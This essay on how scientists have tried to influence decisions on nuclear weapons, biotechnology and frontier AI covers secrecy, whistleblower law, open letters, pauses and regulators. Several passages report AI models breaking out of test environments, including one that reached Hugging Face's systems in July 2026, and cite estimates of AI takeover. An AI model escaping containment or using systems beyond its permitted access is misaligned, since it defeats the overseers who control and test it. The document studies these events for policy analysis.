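In 1978 the editors of The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, asked a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, to write about secrecy in the production of nuclear weapons. Morland had no clearance, but he pieced together from public sources the main idea of the hydrogen bomb, in which X-rays from an atomic explosion compress the fusion fuel. The Department of Energy still argued that the article was "born secret". In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped the magazine from publishing it, fearing that a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the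 way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Morland and the editors refused security clearances, because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could write. They therefore missed the closed hearings on their own article. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended, but could not tell their clients what they had heard.

In September a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information in a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The higher courts never ruled on whether the government can forbid someone to publish an idea he worked out from public sources.

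Secrecy delayed Morland's article by about seven months but could not keep the basic idea from a determined outsider. It more effectively hid the facts that matter for policy, such as how many weapons the country needed or how reliable they were. Morland wanted to open up the debate on nuclear weapons, but there is little sign that his article changed any decision about them. A citizen can oppose an arms race without knowing how X-rays compress fuel, but he needs test results, or the word of someone who has seen them, to judge whether a proposed weapon will work.

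### The 1987 study of directed-energy weapons

In 1983, Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its supporters hoped that directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Many outside physicists doubted this, but supporters could always reply that the critics had not seen the secret results.

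The American Physical Society, the main US professional body for physicists, set up a study group whose members could see classified information about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories chaired it, and several members came from weapons laboratories and military research. The programme's office gave them secret briefings. They published their report in April 1987, after officials had spent months checking it for classified information. The group found that every existing type of beam weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. It estimated that, even in the best circumstances, learning whether such weapons could work and survive an attack would take at least ten years of intensive research.

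Physicists who supported the programme, such as Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory, said the group had made mistakes and was too pessimistic. The study also left out interceptor rockets, which the Pentagon by then planned to deploy first, so it could not show that the whole programme would fail. Its effect on policy is uncertain because Congress was already giving Reagan less money than he asked for. But because of the study, the programme's supporters could no longer claim that secret evidence would answer the critics.

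The group needed official cooperation to do this, because the programme's managers controlled the briefings and the government reviewed the text. Such cooperation was missing in a dispute inside Livermore. In December 1983 Teller told the White House science adviser that the laboratory's X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons work there, thought this was badly misleading and drafted a correction. Although he had every clearance he needed, the laboratory's director would not let him send it. The dispute became public only in 1987.

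### Secrecy in AI companies

AI companies protect their secrets mainly by contract. Employees sign non-disclosure agreements, and some have also faced non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company even if it reveals nothing secret. These can be more restrictive than losing a security clearance. Oppenheimer, who lost his in 1954, could still criticise nuclear policy using public information.

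In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up anonymous channels to their boards and regulators, tolerate open criticism, and not punish employees who went public after those channels had failed. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, point out that nobody could enforce such promises unless the law required them.

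Companies have legitimate secrets. A rival or a foreign government could use a stolen AI model, and a detailed account of how to get dangerous help from a model could help people cause harm. These risks are a good reason to send warnings to a regulator first, but a poor reason for non-disparagement terms, which also cover opinions that reveal no secrets.

### What employees may say in 2026

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report that an employer has broken the law. Many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve illegal conduct, so these laws may not protect someone who reports them.

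California went further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Since 1 January 2026, the law has applied to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It bars them from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. An employee who faces retaliation can sue. Once she has made her case, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, and a court may award her legal fees, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The law also requires companies to provide an anonymous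 channel for internal reports.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the law's whistleblower protections cover. The final text defines a "covered employee" as someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger in other work may not qualify. A reported danger must also be serious enough to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but this threshold does not apply to reports that the company has broken the Act itself.

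This threshold would probably exclude some serious incidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the incident reports that leading AI companies had disclosed by early November showed no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. An employee who accurately predicted the break-in might therefore have warned of harm too small for SB 53 to cover.

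Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, her concerns would probably not count as catastrophic risks under SB 53.

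Unlike most states, New York has a general whistleblower law that can protect a warning of danger even if no one has broken a law. Its attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*). In July 2026, Illinois passed an act protecting employees who raise AI safety concerns, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections for AI workers (Tam summarises the state laws in *United States*).

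Congress has not passed a federal equivalent, though Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the danger involved a crime. That standard already protects civil servants, so courts have experience applying it. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that severance and non-disclosure agreements now discourage employees from going to federal agencies or Congress.

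Grassley offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and in late September he tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic's draft federal bill would also protect whistleblowers.

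An AI company employee who reports a crime to the authorities has reasonable protection in most states, but one who reports a danger that is not a crime has protection only in some. Going to the public is much riskier. SB 53 does not protect an employee who gives confidential documents to a journalist, even if a regulator has ignored her. An employee can publicly state her own opinion if she reveals nothing confidential and has not signed away the right to criticise the company, but in most states her employer can still dismiss her for it.

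## Influence from outside: public dissent, refusal, moratoria and expert networks

Scientists without a formal role, or whose formal advice had failed, have often tried to influence decisions from outside. They have campaigned in public, refused to work, agreed among themselves to halt experiments, and spent years persuading specialists in other countries. Several of these efforts, including some that asked governments to give up weapons, achieved more than the 1949 advice did.

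### Campaigns against the May-Johnson bill and missile defence

In October 1945 Congress took up a bill on who should control atomic energy in peacetime. The War Department had drafted it, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored it. It would have created a part-time commission with a powerful administrator, who could be a serving military officer, and set long prison terms for breaking its security rules. Truman's administration wanted Congress to act quickly, and May's committee at first held only one day of hearings.

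The scientists with the best access supported the bill. Von Hippel recounts that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging its rapid passage. Younger scientists from Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge sent representatives to Washington to oppose it, and within a month they had opened a small volunteer-staffed office and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them. After the scientists protested, May held a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. By the end of the year the bill had stalled, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a full-time civilian commission instead.

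This campaign meets the test for influence fairly well. The administration had wanted the bill, the younger scientists opposed it, and it failed. The scientists were not the only cause, because some of Truman's aides also disliked the bill, which would have given the president little control over the commission. But May had tried to advance the bill before opponents could organise, and the scientists' protests gave those aides time to turn Truman against it. It probably also helped that the dispute was over who would run the programme, so nobody had to give up a weapon.

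In the late 1960s, campaigners against missile defence asked the government to give up a system that President Johnson planned to build. It would have used long-range interceptors with warheads 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Pentagon chose sites in the suburbs of cities such as Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Residents feared an accidental explosion. Near Chicago, physicists from the Argonne laboratory helped to organise the protests. Bethe and Garwin's article added the technical objection that decoys could defeat the system.

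Nixon inherited the plan in 1969, moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings anyway and invited both the scientists and Pentagon officials to testify. On 6 August senators split 50 to 50 on an amendment that would have stopped Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against the amendment, though the tie alone would have defeated it.

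The scientists lost the Senate vote on Safeguard, but they had some influence on policy. Half the Senate still opposed the system after the interceptors were moved away from the suburbs, which suggests that the technical arguments had an effect apart from residents' fears. Anger over the Vietnam War had also made many senators more willing to refuse the Pentagon, so the scientists cannot take credit for all 50 votes. According to von Hippel, the narrow result led the administration to treat Safeguard as something to trade away in talks with the Soviet Union.

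### Refusal: Rotblat and Project Maven

A scientist can refuse to work on a weapon without persuading anyone in government. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He recalled General Groves telling a dinner party at Los Alamos in 1944 that the bomb's purpose was now to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat left at the end of that year, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project. Von Hippel calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

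Rotblat's departure had no effect on the bomb. The laboratory could manage without one physicist, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so none of them could follow his example. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence and a matching responsibility, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Burja and Lerangis draw. The article may be right about scientists as a group, since Los Alamos could not have built the bomb if most of its physicists had left with Rotblat. But a mass refusal needs open discussion beforehand, and the project's secrecy made that very difficult.

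Google's employees could organise much more easily. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google took a contract to help. In the spring of 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

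The employees clearly influenced Google, whose managers had hoped the contract would lead to larger ones. Engineers with their skills could find other jobs quickly, and Google was competing hard to hire more of them. They did not influence the Pentagon, which gave the work to other contractors. Their success at Google did not last either, as the company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

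### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into bacteria that live in the human gut. Other biologists warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers in California had found a fairly simple way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. This technique, called recombinant DNA, meant that many more laboratories could do similar experiments.

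In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but to keep the most dangerous ones off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules based on their conclusions in 1976.

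Few laboratories had mastered the technique by then, and many of the people who ran them knew one another. NIH in the United States and the Medical Research Council in Britain paid for much of the work, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked his next grant as well as his reputation. Companies did not yet sell products made this way. Each laboratory also lost little by waiting, because its rivals were waiting too and everyone knew when the meeting would take place.

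Berg and his colleagues were asking for restraint in laboratories that they and their peers ran, so they did not need to persuade a head of government. The pause therefore supports Burja and Lerangis's claim that reliable influence requires authority. One weakness was that scientists who wanted to get back to work were writing their own rules. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so the agreement dealt almost entirely with laboratory accidents.

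### Arms control networks and the 1972 treaty

After the war, Rotblat helped the philosopher Bertrand Russell recruit eminent scientists to sign a manifesto against nuclear war. Einstein endorsed it shortly before his death in 1955. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler wrote *The emergence of cooperation* partly to explain how ideas from the American expert community reached a treaty. In the late 1950s, strategists and scientists at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, developed a theory of arms control. They argued that two enemies who could not settle their quarrel might still agree on limits that made a surprise attack less tempting. Defending cities against missiles would undermine this goal, because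 a country that thought it could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

Several of these specialists joined or advised the Kennedy administration, where officials took up their ideas. The specialists also tried to persuade the Soviets. Adler gives considerable credit to Szilard, who never held a post at RAND or in government. Szilard had foreseen the nuclear stalemate about ten years before arms control became popular, and he was one of the first to oppose missile defence.

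It took the Americans years to persuade the Soviets to limit missile defence. At a Pugwash meeting in 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against it, and most of their Soviet colleagues disagreed. In June 1967 Robert McNamara made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who thought it wrong to object to weapons that protected people. But in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which, after a protocol was added in 1974, limited each country to one site with 100 interceptors.

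Von Hippel attributes this change partly to conversations between American and Soviet scientists. These took place through Pugwash and at a series of joint meetings on disarmament that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty ran with Mikhail Millionshchikov, one of the leaders of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Not long before he died, Millionshchikov wrote a draft report that gave these informal discussions credit for the treaty. He was judging his own work, so his report is weak evidence on its own.

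Soviet leaders also had a simpler reason to sign the ABM Treaty, since the United States was about to build a more advanced system than theirs. On this view, the Senate's 1969 vote for Safeguard gave Nixon something to trade, and the scientists who opposed the system nearly took it away from him. But this explains why Moscow wanted to limit American defences better than why it agreed to give up nearly all of its own. The scientists' arguments probably made that concession easier to accept.

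In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the Soviet side in more detail and concluded that a country's system of government affects how much scientists can achieve. Soviet scientists had few routes to the leadership, but if one of them convinced the general secretary, policy could change quickly because few people could block the change. American scientists could easily reach Congress and the newspapers, but had more trouble turning that access into policy.

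Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and the Reagan administration refused to join him. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev on arms control, suggested to the American physicist Frank von Hippel that an outside group might verify that the tests had stopped. The following summer American seismologists, working with a private environmental organisation, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, so the scientists had real influence on verification. They had less influence on testing itself, because Gorbachev had declared the pause before Velikhov made his suggestion, and the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1987 when the United States would not stop.

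### Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 at the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. When he visited the army's biological weapons centre at Fort Detrick, he asked why the country wanted such weapons, and his guide told him they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason to get rid of them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it would gain nothing by showing others a cheap way to kill on the same scale.

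In 1967 Meselson and his allies sent President Johnson a petition from about 5,000 scientists on chemical and biological weapons, with little visible effect. His access improved in 1969, when his Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser. He sent Kissinger papers on the subject while the government reviewed its policy. That November Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins (poisons that living things produce), which the military had hoped to keep.

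Nixon had several other reasons to act. His Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review. An accident with nerve gas had killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, and critics of the Vietnam War were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides there. The generals did not much value biological weapons, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon might well have renounced biological weapons without Meselson. The strongest case for Meselson's influence is the decision on toxins, which the November announcement had left open. Officials disagreed about it, and he had written a paper against keeping toxins.

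His argument did not depend on Soviet good faith. This turned out to be important because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

### Ideas that already suited the government

Nixon gave up a defence system that might not have worked and biological weapons that his generals hardly wanted. A sceptic could say that governments adopt scientists' ideas only when the ideas already suit them, and that scientists merely supply reasons for what leaders would have done anyway. Adler partly concedes this, since he describes politicians choosing among the available ideas for political reasons.

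But more than one policy will usually serve a leader's interests. Nixon could have saved money and quietened his critics by shrinking the biological programme, or by promising only that the United States would not use the weapons first. He chose to give them up entirely, and someone had to make the case for that option. Soviet leaders also changed their view of missile defence between 1967 and 1972, although they had much the same cities to defend.

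These cases are limited exceptions to the pattern of the 1940s, when appeals for restraint failed. Scientists won restraint when the leader had little to lose by it, but not in 1949, when every military adviser wanted the hydrogen bomb. AI researchers who ask for restraint are closer to the position of Truman's scientific advisers, because companies and governments think the most capable AI systems are worth a great deal.

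### AI researchers' letters and resignations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced his own AI company that July.

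Few companies could train such systems, just as few laboratories could recombine DNA in 1974, so a small field is not enough to make a pause hold. Most of the people who signed in 2023 had no say over what the leading companies trained. The companies had no common funder who could punish one for breaking a pause, and each stood to lose customers and investors if it stopped alone. Later that year hundreds of experts and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Nautilus notes. The signatories did not call for any particular decision.

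Employees of the leading AI companies wrote the next major letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and there were 1,224 by the next day.

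The employees asked for preparations to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues that this wording won signatures because people could support preparing without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. Signatories disagreed about much else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking.

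Some of the signatories were insiders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They had far more authority over AI than Szilard had over the bomb, but they said competition kept any one company or country from slowing down by itself. This is a difficulty for Burja and Lerangis, because the head of a company can decide what it does and still be unable to get the result he wants. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing. That is weak evidence of the letter's influence, since senior people at both companies had signed it.

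On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade.

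Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within days the leaders of rival companies agreed that development should slow down. Trump replied that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China called the executives' concerns fearmongering. Some critics saw the resignation as part of a plan to win rules that would favour the largest companies. Coxon said he had made the decision to leave himself, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. He may have led the executives to speak sooner, but he probably didn't change their minds, since Amodei had already signed the July letter and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that month that companies might have to pace AI development.

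In November, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50 percent. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 percent over three years. Both figures are personal judgements. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, planned to pass Christiano's warning on to a group of government leaders.

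Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems, and said the industry should leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked the government to do so, according to a Common Dreams news report.

AI researchers are as divided as the physicists were. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those questioned in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But according to TVW, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, calls the risk of an AI takeover overblown and thinks centralised control of AI is the greater danger. A president who does not want to regulate AI can therefore find eminent scientists who agree with him.

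### Decisions that have followed

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law in response to these warnings. The White House reached a voluntary accord with six companies on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The July letter's signatories had asked for a way to pace AI across companies and countries, but the accord mostly concerns auditors and controls inside the six companies. The warnings may have helped bring about the accord, but Trump gave up little by agreeing to it. Some companies also paused work in 2026, mainly after their own models had broken out of tests.

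Many members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July that would let the government order an AI system shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), this was two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in is a likelier cause than the letter, which appeared five days later. The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he introduced it that month with Representative Greg Casar. Sanders already favoured regulating AI, so Coxon may have affected his timing more than his aims.

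Public opinion may matter more than any of the letters. Lau and colleagues report that 64 percent of Americans in a September poll said AI was developing too fast, and that more than half of voters in the November elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Data centres could have the same effect as the interceptor sites of the 1960s, since people who rarely think about superintelligence may still object to a large building near their homes. A new group called Irreplaceable has modelled its campaign to halt frontier AI development on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

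The proposal closest to the July letter is a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House released around the start of December. It would let a federal agency limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to directly address pacing. The letter's signatories may have helped put that option before Congress. However, the draft covers only the United States and has only one Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but Hinton has said Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

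## Government bodies with the power to stop

Some government bodies can order people to stop, by refusing a permit or withholding money, because they license reactors, fund research or decide what companies may sell. Leaders could ignore most of the scientists who advised them or campaigned against them, because advisers and petitioners have no such power.

### Four conditions of a check

An oversight body works as a check if it meets four conditions:

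- It has its own information, so it does not depend on the people it oversees to tell it what is happening.
- It is independent of those people.
- The law allows it to halt the work, and not only to comment on it or punish someone afterwards.
- It is ready to use that power, even against an organisation with powerful friends.

A body's readiness to use its power is the hardest of these to judge. A body that has never halted anything may be timid, or companies may be dropping bad projects before it has to act. The best evidence is a case in which the body stopped something a powerful organisation wanted, or clearly made that organisation back down.

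Whether a government body is independent depends on whom it is supposed to check. An agency that answers to the president can be a good check on a company but not on the president.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run nuclear power stations. It told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it. The Commission could legally stop any company from building or running a reactor by refusing a permit, but it also wanted the industry to succeed.

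In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a new type of reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission, under Lewis Strauss, withheld the report and issued a construction permit that August, leaving the safety questions for later. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the safety advisers legal status and requiring the Commission to publish their reports. Trade unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

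In 1964 the Commission's staff concluded that earthquakes posed too great a risk to a reactor planned at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault, and the company gave up the site. The staff found it harder to be strict about designs that most of the industry had already adopted. The division that developed reactors also controlled most of the money for safety research, and its director, Milton Shaw, cared more about the next generation of reactors. Around 1970 small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. The Commission opened hearings on the problem in January 1972, and engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards.

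The Commission therefore had plenty of experts, but the people promoting reactors decided much of what those experts could study. In October 1974 Congress split it in two, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and weapons and energy research to another new agency. It did so partly because critics objected to the Commission's double role, and partly because Congress and the White House wanted a single agency for energy research after the 1973 oil embargo.

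The new regulator had its own research office and five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three from one party. By law, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 1979 the regulator ordered five reactors in the eastern states to shut down because of an error in the calculations of whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. The order came two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so the regulator was not reacting to public alarm. It failed to prevent that accident, which happened at a different plant for different reasons.

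Its independence has weakened since. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

### Control through research grants

NIH had narrower power over recombinant DNA, since it could only withdraw its grants from laboratories that broke the rules it issued after the Asilomar meeting. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his funding.

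Companies that took no federal money could ignore NIH's rules, and bills to cover them failed in Congress. NIH also relied on laboratories to report on themselves, and it funded the research it regulated. This resembled the Atomic Energy Commission's double role, although NIH had no product to sell.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had wider legal power. In July 1976 it halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, and it later extended the halt. A board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, studied the research and recommended letting it resume with a few precautions beyond the NIH rules. In February 1977 the council made the NIH rules and the extra precautions binding on every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it. The council had little information of its own, but it was independent of the scientists and willing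 to stop them. The pause did no lasting harm to research in Cambridge.

### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government set up in 2004, had no power to stop research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, working separately with NIH money, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the board recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the results without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

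The board met again in March and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The members had some good reasons. Fouchier had made it clearer that his virus rarely killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and officials had found no practical way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. But one member, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the agenda and the speakers to favour publication.

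The board saw the papers only after the experiments were over. It could not have blocked publication either, because the American rule that classifies nuclear weapons data from the moment it is created does not cover biology. The Dutch government used its legal power to require Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to Science. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. In 2014 NIH replaced 11 of the board's members, including critics of this research, and described the change as normal turnover.

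### From the funding pause to the order of 2025

In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories had a run of accidents. Dozens of workers may have come into contact with live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects, though it later exempted about half of them. The government could only ask privately funded researchers to stop such experiments.

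The pause ended in December 2017, when a review process replaced it. NIH and other funders referred risky proposals to a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services, which advised on whether to fund them. The committee did not publish its members' names and reviewed only a handful of projects. It knew only about the projects that funders chose to refer, and in 2023 GAO criticised the department for giving funders no clear standard for that choice.

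NIH also had trouble getting information. It had told the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that paid for bat virus research in Wuhan, to report at once if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that the group had failed to report a result promptly. EcoHealth denied breaking the rule. NIH added that the viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

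The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. His order cut off federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Offenders could lose federal grants for up to five years. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, but officials missed the September deadline for the new policy.

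That order put strong limits on scientists, but it left the decision to the president and his officials and created no body that could restrain the government. It also relied mainly on the threat of withholding federal money. Companies that train frontier AI models do not depend on research grants, so a similar threat would influence them much less.

### Europe's powers over AI and the Illinois audits

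The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has the broadest legal powers over frontier AI of any body considered here. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and extra duties for those whose models pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

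The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts, if necessary with access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

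The European Commission's AI Office, which does most of this work, also has the job of promoting AI in Europe. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, but the AI Office's is milder because most of the companies concerned are American. The office can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot easily stop a company in California from training one or using it internally. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a ban on European sales would not have prevented it. Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission would withdraw a popular American model, especially if Washington threatened trade retaliation.

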